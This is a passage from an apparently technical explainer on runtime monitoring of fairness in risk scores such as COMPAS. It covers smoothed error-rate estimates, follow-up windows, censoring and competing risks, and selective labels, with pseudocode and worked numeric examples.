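
Once a trial is complete, the monitor needs to remember very little about it. For each group it keeps the four numbers from which the two error rates follow: how many people re-offended, how many of those had a flag, how many did not re-offend, and how many of those had a flag. In plain pseudocode, with ProPublica's cut-off and the first-screening rule, the procedure looks like this:

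```
cutoff = 4
epsilon = 0.1

for each group g:
    re[g] = 0           # people with Y = 1
    re_flag[g] = 0      # people with Y = 1 and a flag
    no[g] = 0           # people with Y = 0
    no_flag[g] = 0      # people with Y = 0 and a flag

when SCREEN(id, group, score) arrives:
    if id has no open trial:
        open a trial with group, flag = (score > cutoff), Y = 0

when RECIDIVISM(id) arrives:
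    if id has an open trial:
        set Y = 1 in that trial

once a day:
    for each trial that opened 730 days ago:
        if Y = 1: add 1 to re[group]
                  if flag: add 1 to re_flag[group]
        if Y = 0: add 1 to no[group]
                  if flag: add 1 to no_flag[group]
        close the trial
    for each group g:
        TPR[g] = re_flag[g] / re[g]     # skip if re[g] = 0
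        FPR[g] = no_flag[g] / no[g]     # skip if no[g] = 0
    if max(TPR) - min(TPR) > epsilon
       or max(FPR) - min(FPR) > epsilon:
        raise an alarm
```

The RTLola version has the same structure. It creates a small record for each new person, deletes it after 730 days to free the memory, and keeps one set of counters per group. The published listing covers only the TPR. According to the paper, the FPR needs matching counters for people who did not re-offend.

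Nothing reaches the counters before day 730, because only then is it certain that a person has gone two years without a new offence. After that the example log gives these rates:

| Day | Person counted | TPR, group A | TPR, group B | FPR, group A | FPR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 730 | 0 and 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | none yet | none yet |
| 731 | 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | none yet | 1 of 1 |
| 735 | 3 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
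| 736 | 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 738 | 5 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |

The alarm goes off on the first day, when the TPR gap is 100 percentage points, based on only two people. By day 738 both gaps are down to 50 points, still five times the tolerance. Person 2's new offence on day 740 has no effect because that trial closed on day 731.

Even with many more cases, an alarm describes only the record so far. In *Runtime Verification for Algorithmic Fairness*, a bachelor's thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, Wagenpfeil (2023) points out that no finite record can show a system to be unfair in the long run. A university that has accepted a hundred women and no men could still balance its admissions by accepting a hundred men. The monitor avoids this problem by checking only whether the rates from the start of the log until today differ by more than ε, so the alarm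 can stop later.

### Smoothing the early estimates

To keep the first few cases from setting off the alarm, Baumeister and colleagues add imaginary cases to the counts. Each rate becomes

(hits + γκ) / (cases + κ)

For the TPR, the cases are the group's re-offenders and the hits are the re-offenders who were flagged. The prior rate γ is a guess at the rate made before any data arrive, and its weight κ is the number of imaginary cases behind that guess. The result is a maximum a posteriori estimate, which is the most probable value of the rate for someone who started out thinking all rates equally likely, then saw the κ imaginary cases, a share γ of them hits, and then the real data.

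Wagenpfeil explains the idea with a coin. If we have reason to think it lands heads 60% of the time, we can start the count at six heads and four tails, so that a single real flip moves the estimate only slightly. In another example from the thesis, a university accepts all three women who apply and rejects the only man, so the raw acceptance rates are 100% and 0%. After adding six imaginary accepted applicants of each sex, the rates are 9 of 9 and 6 of 7, and the gap falls from 1.0 to 0.143, within the example's tolerance of 0.2.

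Smoothing only requires different starting values in the program. The RTLola listing for COMPAS starts the count of re-offenders at 100 and the count of flagged re-offenders at 50, so κ is 100 and γ is 0.5. With those values, neither gap in the example log exceeds one percentage point. On day 730, group A's TPR is 51/101 and group B's is 50/101.

Smoothing also delays the alarm when a system really is unfair, and we can work out by how much. Suppose each group has n cases, with h₁ hits in one and h₂ in the other. The difference between the smoothed rates is

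(h₁ + γκ) / (n + κ) − (h₂ + γκ) / (n + κ) = (h₁ − h₂) / (n + κ)

The prior rate cancels when one smoothed rate is subtracted from the other, so the smoothed gap equals the raw gap, (h₁ − h₂) / n, times n / (n + κ). With κ = 100, smoothing cuts the gap to a third of its raw size when each group has 50 cases and to half when each has 100.

If the raw gap stays at its true value g, the smoothed gap reaches the tolerance at n = κε / (g − ε). For κ = 100 and ε = 0.1 this gives:

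| True gap | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50 |
| 0.20 | 100 |
| 0.15 | 200 |
| 0.12 | 500 |
| 0.10 or less | never reaches ε, or only in the limit |

For the TPR these are re-offenders, not people screened. If 40% of a group re-offends, 100 re-offenders take about 250 screenings.

### When one group is much smaller

The prior rate γ cancels only when the groups have the same number of cases. A smoothed rate is a weighted average of the raw rate and γ, with a weight of n / (n + κ) on the raw rate. A small group's estimate therefore stays close to γ long after a large group's estimate has moved away from it.

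Suppose a system is perfectly fair and has a TPR of 0.9 in both groups, with 1,000 re-offenders in one and 50 in the other. With κ = 100 and γ = 0.5, the estimates are

(900 + 50) / (1,000 + 100) = 0.864

(45 + 50) / (50 + 100) = 0.633

The monitor reports a gap of 0.23, more than twice the tolerance, although the raw gap is zero. If the larger group always has twenty times as many cases as the smaller group, the alarm starts at about the smaller group's second case and continues until that group has 274 cases.

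Unequal group sizes can also hide or reverse a real gap. If the large group's TPR is 0.7 and the small group's is 0.9, with the same numbers of cases, the smoothed rates are 0.682 and 0.633. A true difference of 20 points in one direction then looks like about 5 points in the other, and the alarm does not go off. This example is derived from the formula alone. Baumeister and colleagues do not report such a case, and mention only that the influence of κ and γ fades as samples accumulate.

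When a group has no cases, its rate comes entirely from the smoothing. In ProPublica's full data, the smoothed FPR is 45.1% for Black defendants and 25.1% for white defendants, close to the raw rates. If the county had just screened the first member of a third group, that group's FPR would start at 50%, higher than either. Comparing the highest rate with the lowest would then set off the alarm at a gap of 25 points, even though there would be no data on the new group's error rates.

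*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) reports the same weakness in a similar correction for many small groups, such as combinations of race, sex and age. It warns that with few samples the prior almost completely determines the result, which then "cannot be trusted". It also describes the opposite risk for an empty group. If the group starts in the middle of the range, it affects neither the highest nor the lowest rate, so the monitor can overlook the people whom the system treats worst.

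The prior has less effect on the estimate when a subgroup has more data. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), the interval for the disparity in the smallest subgroup was −0.19 to 0.49 with an uninformative prior, and −0.24 to 0.01 with a prior taken from the training data and given half its normal weight. In the largest subgroup, the two intervals were nearly the same, at −0.13 to −0.10 and −0.14 to −0.11.

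Wagenpfeil saw part of the problem and warns that in a smaller group the prior can "outvote the actual decisions". In the thesis's first design, the number of imaginary applicants grew with every new seminar. Wagenpfeil fixed κ to stop this growth, and concludes that the new formula can handle groups of very different sizes. But with κ fixed at 100, a group with 50 real cases still has 100 imaginary ones.

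A better choice of γ would help more. In the 2025 paper, the prior rate can change as data arrive. For a seminar with a known number of places, for example, γ can be the ratio of places to applicants. An auditor of COMPAS could set γ to the pooled rate of all groups. In the fair example the pooled rate is 945 of 1,050, or 0.9, so both smoothed rates are also 0.9. With two groups the pooled rate always lies between the two raw rates, so smoothing can shrink a gap but cannot create or reverse one. The 20-point gap above would appear as a 7-point gap in the right direction. That is still too small to set off the alarm, because 50 cases are little evidence against a prior that counts as 100 cases.

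Smoothing also gives a single number with no margin of error. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that output an estimate with an error bound after each observation, for systems that can be modeled as Markov chains (processes in which the next step depends only on the current state). Baumeister and colleagues see RTLola's advantage as its ability to express time conditions like "within 730 days of the screening" directly, without preprocessing the data.

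### Simulated hiring

The first experiment in the 2025 paper simulates a company with no hiring limit. Men have a 50% chance of being hired in both versions, while women have a 50% chance in the fair version and a 20% chance in the unfair one. The monitor compares acceptance rates, so it tests demographic parity rather than equalized odds and does not have to wait for an outcome. The settings were κ = 24, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1.

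The fair company never set off the alarm, while the unfair company set it off continuously from about time point 85. By the formula above, a true gap of 0.3 should reach the tolerance after 12 applicants of each sex, assuming the raw gap equals the true gap. With only 12 random decisions per group, the two can differ.

The fair company was an easy test, however, because its true acceptance rate of 0.5 equaled the prior rate. Smoothing therefore could not produce a gap, even if far more men applied than women. A harder test would be a company that hires 90% of both sexes but has few female applicants.

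The team also simulated students applying for seminar places, partly to choose κ and ε and partly to measure speed. RTLola was faster than both SQLite, an ordinary database, and RisingWave, a database designed for streams. RTLola updates its counters with each new entry, whereas the team's simple SQLite version reruns the whole query. The team stopped the slower of two tests at 500 applicants because SQLite already took more than 100 seconds. Broward County hardly needs this speed, since Larson and colleagues found 11,757 people with pretrial scores there over two years, or about 16 a day.

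### The COMPAS replay

For the second experiment, Baumeister and colleagues sorted ProPublica's records by time and fed them to the monitor as if arriving live. They used κ = 100, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and ran the comparison for every combination of groups. The published curves are for Black and white defendants.

The alarm came less than a month after the first outcomes were settled, because the two groups' FPRs quickly moved apart. The gap then stayed well above the tolerance. The screenings begin in January 2013, so a monitor running at the time would have raised the alarm in early 2015, more than a year before ProPublica's article. The authors argue that the initial two-year wait matters comparatively little for a tool that courts use for a long time.

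The replay's specification counts scores above 6 as high risk and attributes that threshold to ProPublica, but ProPublica's reporters counted every score of 5 or more. The curves therefore can't be compared directly with ProPublica's 45% and 23%.

The cut-off also affects how soon the alarm should come. At ProPublica's cut-off, the FPR gap is 21.4 points, which would reach the tolerance once each group has about 88 people without a new arrest. The file has 1,488 white defendants without a new arrest from roughly fifteen months of screenings, or about a hundred a month, so we would expect an alarm within a month. A stricter cut-off should take longer because the gap is smaller. The gap is 11 points when only scores of 8 and above count, and even a gap of 15 points would need 200 people per group, or about two months. The reported timing fits ProPublica's cut-off better than the printed one,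 though an unusual run of early cases could also explain it.

Either way, the replay shows that the method can find a large gap in real records soon after outcomes become available. It is a weaker test of false alarms, because COMPAS has a gap of this kind under all of these definitions. Smoothing also does the least harm when groups are large and similar in size, as these two are.

### FairMon

Writing such a monitor in RTLola takes some skill. The TPR half of the COMPAS specification alone runs to 30 lines, and the authors themselves describe the process as error-prone even for experts. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, add operators for probabilities to the language and a graphical interface that plots the rates and marks each alarm with a red bar. If the log already contains each person's group, flag and outcome, an auditor can now write the FPR test almost as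 it appears in the definition:

```
alarm if |flag.prob(given: A and not re-offended)
          - flag.prob(given: B and not re-offended)| > epsilon
```

The paper presents a line of this form as equalized odds, but that line covers only people who did not re-offend. A full test needs a second line for people who did.

The new operators accept a prior rate and a weight, so smoothing no longer depends on the starting values of counters. They can also restrict an estimate to a recent period, such as the last 60 seconds or the last year. When the two options are combined, the effect of smoothing never fades, because the number of cases in a window stops growing. If a window always holds 100 cases per group and κ is 100, the monitor permanently halves every gap. With ε = 0.1, a steady true gap of 0.2 would then never clearly exceed the tolerance. FairMon also checks that every probability lies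 between 0 and 1, which catches some programming mistakes before they distort a result.

These operators shorten the TPR specification for COMPAS from 30 lines to 13 and reduce its computed streams from seven to three. The printed versions differ in two ways, although Baumeister and colleagues describe their behaviour as the same. The short version updates the rate whenever someone re-offends, instead of waiting until day 730. It also sets no prior, so its early estimates can swing as widely as those in the example log.

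The second application in the 2026 paper is much larger. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms must state reasons for their moderation decisions, and a public database collects these statements. Instagram alone adds about 5.5 million records a day. One of the paper's tests needed only about 380,000 of them, and filtering on the server cut the loading time from nearly two hours to eight minutes.

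For the Google Play Store in December 2025, the tool compared the share of moderation that was automatic in different languages. The share was consistently above 90% for Italian and English. For German, it often fell below 80% and then rose to almost 100% at weekends, a pattern that would not be visible in a monthly average. The authors suggest there may be too few fluent human moderators for some languages.

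This comparison resembles demographic parity. To test equalized odds, the monitor would also need to know which posts really broke the rules.

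## When can a case be counted if its outcome comes late?

The COMPAS monitor counts no one until 730 days after screening, even a person who re-offends the next day. Those 730 days are the follow-up window, the time that must pass before every outcome is settled. If a person is arrested within the window, Y = 1 is certain that day, but Y = 0 is certain only when the window ends.

The two-year period comes from Northpointe's practitioner guide, which gives it as the period covered by the score's predictions. Larson and colleagues also cite a study of 25,000 federal prisoners in which most of those who re-offended did so within two years of release.

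### Counting cases as they resolve

Suppose an auditor adds each person to the counts as soon as their outcome is known. The FPR cannot be computed for the first two years, because nobody counts as Y = 0 until then. The TPR can be computed from the first arrest, but early on it covers only the people who re-offended fastest. If high scorers re-offend sooner as well as more often, the early TPR is too high.

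In the invented example below, a county uses a tool to screen two groups on the same day. Each group has 100 people who will re-offend within two years, and the tool flags 60 of them, so the true TPR is 60% in both. In group A the flagged re-offenders commit their new offenses sooner than the unflagged ones, and in group B they don't.

| Months since screening | Group A: flagged, of all re-offenders so far | TPR | Group B: flagged, of all re-offenders so far | TPR | Gap |
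|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 of 40 | 75% | 24 of 40 | 60% | 15 points |
| 12 | 45 of 65 | 69% | 39 of 65 | 60% | 9 points |
| 18 | 54 of 84 | 64% | 51 of 85 | 60% | 4 points |
| 24 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 60 of 100 | 60% | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, a monitor would raise a false alarm at six months.

For COMPAS the effect is probably smaller. Larson and colleagues estimate that people with high scores re-offend at 3.5 times the rate of people with low scores. If both rates are constant over time and a quarter of low scorers re-offend within two years, then 35% of the high scorers who re-offend in that period do so in the first six months, against 28% of the low scorers who re-offend. A true TPR of 60% would then be estimated as 65% from the first six months of data. An error of that size in every group would not change the gap between groups, but the estimated gap could be wrong if high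 scores were more strongly linked to fast re-offending in one group than in another.

Counting everyone who has not yet re-offended as Y = 0 is no better. Suppose each group also has 100 people who never re-offend, 30 of them flagged, so the true FPR is 30%. At six months, the people without a new arrest still include 60 future re-offenders per group, of whom 30 are flagged in group A and 36 in group B. The apparent FPRs are therefore 60/160 = 37.5% in group A and 66/160 = 41.3% in group B.

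The monitor avoids both errors by counting every person on the day their window closes, whatever the outcome. Its results therefore always describe the system as it was one window earlier. Broward County had screened more than 11,000 people by the time its first case could be counted. If Northpointe had revised the score after a year, the monitor would have spent another year evaluating the old version.

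### The error in ProPublica's file

ProPublica's two-year file contains the cases an auditor would have after counting each one as soon as its outcome was known. According to the filter quoted in *Predicting Crime*, a notebook on the same data, the reporters kept people who had re-offended within two years "or had at least two years outside of a correctional facility". The records ended on April 1, 2016, so people screened after April 1, 2014 could be included only if they had re-offended.

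Barenstein found the mistake by sorting the file by screening date, which no one seems to have tried in the three years since its release:

| Date of screening | Share of people in the file who re-offended |
|---|---|
| January to March 2013 | 38.4% |
| April to December 2013 | about 35% in each quarter |
| January to March 2014 | 35.2% |
| April to June 2014 | 99.1% |
| July to December 2014 | 100% |

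Removing the 998 surplus re-offenders cuts the number of people in the file who re-offended within two years from 3,251 to 2,253, and the overall re-offence rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. ProPublica therefore kept 44% too many re-offenders. Northpointe used the same file in its rebuttal, as did Flores and co-authors in their defence, and neither noticed the problem. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists it as a form of data leakage. A model that had the screening date as an input could pick out 998 re-offenders from that date alone.

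### Why the error rates survived

The surplus re-offenders barely changed ProPublica's error rates, and a little algebra explains why. Suppose a file contains a share s₁ of all the people with Y = 1 and a share s₀ of all the people with Y = 0, selected without regard to their scores. The TPR in the file is

(s₁ × flagged people with Y = 1) / (s₁ × all people with Y = 1)

and s₁ cancels. In the FPR, s₀ cancels in the same way. Each rate looks at people with one outcome only, so it makes no difference how many people with the other outcome are in the file. Medical researchers rely on this when they recruit fixed numbers of sick and healthy people to evaluate a test.

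The predictive value mixes the two outcomes, and there the shares do not cancel:

correct flags per wrong flag, in the file = (s₁ / s₀) × correct flags per wrong flag, in reality

ProPublica's filter made s₁ / s₀ about 1.44 times what it should have been. That raised the number of correct flags per wrong flag from 1.10 to 1.59, and the PPV from 52% to 61%.

The cancellation fails if selection also depends on the score. It could well have here, because the surplus re-offenders had only 15 to 24 months in which to be arrested, so those who would have been arrested later are missing. But 62% of these 998 people were flagged (scored 5 or more), compared with 63% of the re-offenders who belong in the file. If 90% of the 998 had been flagged, the file's TPR would have been 71% instead of 63%.

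Barenstein's tables by race show a slightly larger change. COMPAS flagged 72% of Black re-offenders in both the surplus and the rest, but 54% of white re-offenders in the surplus and 51% in the rest. Removing the surplus widens the TPR gap from 19.7 to 20.9 points, so ProPublica's mistake made COMPAS look slightly fairer on this measure.

### Time in custody

A defendant in jail has little opportunity to be arrested again. Defendants in ProPublica's data were free for 623 days on average, with a standard deviation of 329, so many spent a large part of the window in jail.

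Baumeister and colleagues' monitor counts 730 calendar days, including any spent in jail. Someone who spends 20 months of them in jail will probably count as Y = 0. If the judge detained this person because of a high score, the score then counts as a false positive partly because the court acted on it, and the false positive rate rises.

ProPublica counted only time at liberty, so a non-re-offender needed two years out of jail to enter the file. This gives everyone the same opportunity to re-offend, but follow-up ends later for people who have been in jail. The reporters left out non-re-offenders who had not reached two years when the records ended. Barenstein estimates that about 90% of non-re-offenders screened during 2013 had two years at liberty, but only 71% of those screened just before April 1, 2014 did. He suggests an earlier cut-off date for both re-offenders and non-re-offenders.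 Moving it to January 15, 2014 hardly changes the re-offence rate, which becomes 36.3%.

That is reassuring about the base rate but is weak evidence about the false positive rate. If flagged people spend longer in jail, the filter removes them more often than it removes unflagged people, so selection depends on the score.

### Correcting for people who drop out of sight

Statisticians call a case *censored* when observation ends before the outcome is settled. Besides custody, the cause may be that the records stop or the person moves away. Barenstein could not tell whether a defendant who left Florida and committed a crime elsewhere would appear in the data at all. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) warns that ignoring censoring can bias both error rates, and a small invented group shows how:

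| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 100 | 100 |
| Re-offend in year 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Drop out of sight at the end of year 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Re-offend in year 2 | 15 | 10 |
| Complete two years without re-offending | 45 | 80 |

An auditor who drops the 20 censored people gets a true positive rate of 35 out of 55 (64%) and a false positive rate of 45 out of 125 (36%).

The Kaplan–Meier method still uses the first year of data from the 20 flagged people whose second year is unknown. It estimates the chance of not re-offending in each period from the people still under observation, then multiplies these chances. Of the 100 flagged people, 80 got through year 1 without re-offending, and 45 of the 60 still under observation got through year 2, so the chance of getting through both is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. We therefore expect 40 of the 100 to re-offend. The data for the 100 unflagged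 people is complete, and 20 of them re-offend. The TPR is then 40 out of 60, or 67%, and the FPR is 60 out of 140, or 43%, which is seven points higher than when the 20 people were dropped.

*Time-dependent AUC with right-censored data* (2012) surveys this approach and a second one, which weights each settled case by the inverse of its chance of still being observed. In the example, 60 of the 80 flagged people who got through year 1 were still being observed, a chance of 75%. Each flagged person whose outcome came in year 2 therefore counts as 1 / 0.75, or 1.33 people. The 15 later re-offenders count as 20 and the 45 non-re-offenders as 60, which gives the same TPR and FPR as before.

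The weights have to reflect who drops out. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) proposes a fairness measure for scores that rank people by how soon an event will happen. It estimates a separate censoring curve for each group and assumes that, within a group, dropping out is unrelated to the score. This assumption fails where courts detain high scorers. In the example, using one weight for the whole group would leave the FPR at 36%, because flagged and unflagged non-re-offenders would count equally. An auditor of COMPAS should therefore compute the weights separately for flagged and unflagged people in each group. The estimators in *Cumulative/Dynamic Time-Dependent ROC Analysis for Left-Truncated and Right-Censored Data* (2025) also allow the weights to depend on other recorded characteristics, and can handle people who come under observation late, such as a defendant released months after screening.

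Both methods also assume that the people who drop out would have re-offended at the same rate as similar people who stay. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) treats the case where the rates differ, known as informative censoring, as a separate problem. A crude safeguard is to calculate the FPR under both extremes. In the example, it is 45% if none of the 20 people who dropped out would have re-offended, and 36% if all of them would have, which is the figure the auditor got by excluding them.

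Survival methods still require the initial wait. Before day 730, nobody has been observed for 730 days, so the chance of still being observed is zero and the weights are undefined. After that, survival methods let the auditor use the partial records of people screened more recently. Barenstein applied Kaplan–Meier to all 10,331 defendants with usable records, including everyone screened in late 2014, and estimated a two-year re-offence rate of 34%, close to the 37% in the corrected file and well below the 46% in ProPublica's file.

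### Death is not censoring

If the 20 flagged people in the example had died, Kaplan–Meier would give the wrong re-offence rate. The dead cannot re-offend, so their outcome is known to be Y = 0, and the rate among flagged people is 35%, not 40%. Statisticians call death a *competing risk* in this case because it prevents re-offending.

Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025) prove in *Competing Risks* how much treating a competing event as censoring inflates the estimated risk. The excess, as a share of the inflated estimate, equals the probability that the competing event came first among people who would otherwise have had the outcome. In the example, 5 of the 40 expected re-offenders died first, so the excess is (40 − 35) / 40, or 12.5% of the estimate. If one group is more likely to die, its risk is inflated more. In simulations, more flexible models did not remove this difference.

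The real data come from the Framingham Heart Study, which followed 4,434 patients for over 20 years. During the study, 26% of patients aged 50 or over died of causes other than heart disease, compared with 11% of younger patients. Modelling those deaths separately made the predicted risks more accurate for both age groups, but more so for the older patients. The improvement was clearest at one year and close to zero at ten years.

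Return to custody can be handled in the same way. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, followed 8,690 Broward defendants from their first release and found that 2,410 were rearrested. They compared Black and white defendants within each risk category, which is closer to a test of calibration than of equalized odds. Among people rated low-risk, Black defendants were rearrested sooner and more often than white defendants, whether the analysis treated return to custody as censoring or as a competing event. Within each category, they detected no racial difference in returns to custody without a new offence. Custody after release is therefore unlikely to explain the racial difference in rearrest, though detention before release could still affect the error rates.

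### When the group label is late

A case also cannot be counted until the auditor knows the person's group. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied the records of 5.3 million American primary care patients whose race was eventually recorded. Race was recorded late for 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for over half. Patients with late labels were older and less healthy, so the patients counted early did not represent their groups. Right after the first quarter of 2018, Asian and Pacific Islander patients in Arkansas seemed to have about the same rate of hypertension as Hispanic patients. With three more years of race labels, the gap for that quarter was more than five percentage points.

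These are gaps in diagnoses rather than in error rates, but a monitor of TPRs has the same problem if the delay before a re-offender's label arrives is related to the score. Waiting for the labels solves it but means a longer delay for some groups. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) predicts, without a full proof, that the group with the worst combination of small numbers and long delays will limit how fast a system can learn which classifier is fair. Stopping the clock during custody could put a group in this position if its members spend more time in jail.

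### Windows in lending, hiring and medicine

Which rate has to wait depends on which outcome consists of nothing happening. In lending Y = 1 means repayment, so the early news is about Y = 0:

| Use | Known as soon as it happens | Known only when the window closes | Rate that has to wait | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | New arrest (Y = 1) | No new arrest (Y = 0) | FPR | 2 years for COMPAS |
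| Lending | Default (Y = 0) | No default (Y = 1) | TPR | 18 to 24 months in the credit data of Hardt and colleagues |
| Hiring people who will stay | Resignation (Y = 0) | Still employed (Y = 1) | TPR | The employer's choice |
| Preventing heart disease | Heart disease (Y = 1) | No heart disease (Y = 0) | FPR | 10 years |

Defendants who stay out of trouble and borrowers who pay have the strongest claim to protection, and the rate that protects them is the one the court and the lender can estimate only late. A lender that counted cases as they resolved would at first know only how it had treated people who defaulted.

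Each field also has its own competing events. Jeanselme and colleagues list early repayment for loans, and layoff, disability and retirement for resignations. Early repayment helps an auditor because it establishes that Y = 1 before the window closes. A layoff is harder to classify, since the employer never learns whether the person would have stayed.

The ten-year window in medicine comes from how doctors use the score. American guidelines suggest cholesterol-lowering drugs for people over 40 whose ten-year risk is at least 10%. Waiting for those outcomes would mean judging a score by decisions made a decade ago, so it makes sense to also compute the rates at one and five years, as Jeanselme and colleagues did for accuracy. A shorter window is valid if it applies to both outcomes, but it changes what Y means. For example, a patient who falls ill in year 3 has Y = 0 at one year and Y = 1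 at five.

A short window can also miss a difference that a longer one would reveal. Han and colleagues found a racial difference in rearrests among low-risk defendants in Broward County, but it became statistically detectable only on day 270. Their test would not have detected it if they had stopped at six months.

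## What if outcomes or group labels are missing or wrong?

Some outcomes never arrive. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether a defendant re-offends before trial only if a judge releases them. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome, and these labels are selective because past decisions determined who has one.

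### When only flagged people have outcomes

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants from group A and offers a loan to the 400 who pass, of whom 300 repay. Of the 600 it rejects, 150 would also have repaid, but the lender can't know this. The actual TPR is 300 out of 450, or 67%.

A monitor that counts only people with known outcomes sees 300 people who repaid, all of them flagged, and 100 who defaulted, also all flagged. It reports a TPR and an FPR of 100%. It would report the same for any other group, including one that the lender treats much worse:

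| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offered a loan | 400 | 200 |
| Offered a loan and repaid | 300 | 150 |
| Rejected, but would have repaid | 150 | 250 |
| True TPR | 67% | 38% |
| True FPR | 18% | 8% |
| TPR and FPR from known outcomes | 100% | 100% |

The groups appear to have perfect parity, although their true positive rates differ by 29 points. Predictive values don't reveal this gap, since 75% of borrowers in each group repay. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that demographic parity is the exception because it can be measured without outcomes.

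If a court jailed every flagged defendant and released all the others, the known outcomes would all belong to unflagged people, and the measured true and false positive rates would both be 0% in every group. Real judges depart from the score, so the measured rates fall between 0% and the actual rates. The error is then harder to notice because the measured rates look plausible.

### Auditing some of the rejected

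The most reliable solution is to collect outcomes for a random sample of the people whose outcomes are missing. If the lender randomly picks 60 of group A's 600 rejected applicants and lends to them anyway, we expect about 15 to repay. Each of the 60 represents ten rejected applicants, so we estimate that the lender missed 150 repayers and that the TPR is 300 / (300 + 150), or 67%. In a monitor like the one for COMPAS, each audited person would add ten to the counters instead of one.

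Auditing only a sample adds uncertainty. In about 95% of such audits, between 9 and 21 of the 60 would repay, which gives TPR estimates from 77% down to 59%. The audit alone contributes a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 4.7 points. Ordinary sampling error would be 2.2 points even if every outcome were known, and the two combine to 5.2. If both groups have errors of this size, the standard error of the gap is over seven points, which is large for a tolerance of ten. Auditing 240 people instead of 60 would reduce the combined error for one group from 5.2 points to 2.9.

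An audit also costs money, since about 45 of the 60 borrowers will default. *Hidden Tails* (2026) proposes collecting further outcomes where they remove the most ambiguity per unit of cost. The paper studies the risk of rare, large losses, not error rates, but a lender could apply the same principle by auditing more of the applicants whose repayment is hardest to predict. The lender must then weight each audited applicant by one divided by their chance of selection.

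A court can hardly release people at random if it believes they are dangerous. It has to rely on outcomes produced by other people's decisions, and that requires assumptions.

### Verification bias in medical tests

Medicine met this problem long before machine learning did. Doctors confirm a diagnosis by biopsy mostly when a cheaper test is positive, so the patients with known outcomes are not typical. The resulting error is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. An invented example shows the method:

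| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 |
| Had a biopsy | 160 | 80 |
| Ill, among those with a biopsy | 80 | 4 |
| Ill, estimated for all patients | 100 | 40 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the TPR is 80 of 84 (95%) and the FPR is 80 of 156 (51%). The correction takes the illness rate among biopsied patients with each test result and applies it to everyone with that result. It estimates that 50% of the 200 patients with a positive test and 5% of the 800 with a negative test are ill. The corrected TPR is then 100 of 140 (71%), and the corrected FPR is 100 of 860 (12%).

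Verification bias can also create a gap in TPR between groups. If doctors biopsied 400 patients with negative tests in a second, otherwise identical group, they would find 20 ill people instead of 4. The uncorrected TPR would be 80% in that group and 95% in the first, although the test works equally well in both.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result and the same recorded characteristics, having a biopsy is unrelated to being ill. Statisticians call such data *missing at random*. If doctors chose the 80 patients because they looked unwell, and nobody recorded this, then fewer than 5% of the others are ill and the corrected TPR is too low.

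In a similar method called reject inference, lenders fit a model to the people they accepted and use its predictions as outcomes for the people they rejected. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) applies this to fairness measures, and notes that without further assumptions, data with outcomes only for selected people cannot determine any measure that depends on the outcome. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, instead weight the known outcomes, as in the audit. This weighting requires that everyone has some chance of a known outcome.

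A strict cut-off breaks that requirement. If the lender has never accepted anyone with a score below 500, a model of repayment below 500 is pure extrapolation. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the records contain everything relevant. They suggest filling in missing outcomes where experts reliably make the same decision, using the outcome that decision implies. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice against one group, the filled-in outcomes will reflect it and the audit will count the prejudiced decisions as correct.

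### Judges who differ in leniency

Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. Their method, called contraction, starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known. It then removes those the tool rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed, until the number still free matches a stricter judge's. Comparing re-offending in this remaining group with re-offending among the people the stricter judge released shows which selection was better. The method works only if cases are assigned to judges at random, so that all judges see similar defendants. It also cannot evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge.

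Contraction measures how often released people re-offend, but differences in leniency can also help estimate the TPR and FPR. Suppose the lender's tool only advises, and loan officers can also lend to people it rejects. Applications go to officers at random, and the most lenient one lends to 900 of 1,000 applicants in group A, of whom 440 repay. Anywhere from 0 to all 100 of the remaining applicants would have repaid, so the group contains 440 to 540 repayers per 1,000 applicants. The tool approved 300 of these repayers, so its TPR is between 56% and 68%.

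We only needed to know how many rejected applicants would have repaid, not which ones. According to *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull use the same fact to study bail decisions. Because judges are assigned nearly at random, the researchers can compare how judges treat people from different groups who have the same true outcome, using each group's average outcome rather than every individual's.

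### Bounds

An auditor who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still calculate the highest and lowest possible TPR, as with defendants who can't be traced. If none of group A's 600 rejected applicants would have repaid, the TPR is 100%. If all of them would have, it is 300 of 900, or 33%. With ranges this wide in both groups, either group could have the higher TPR.

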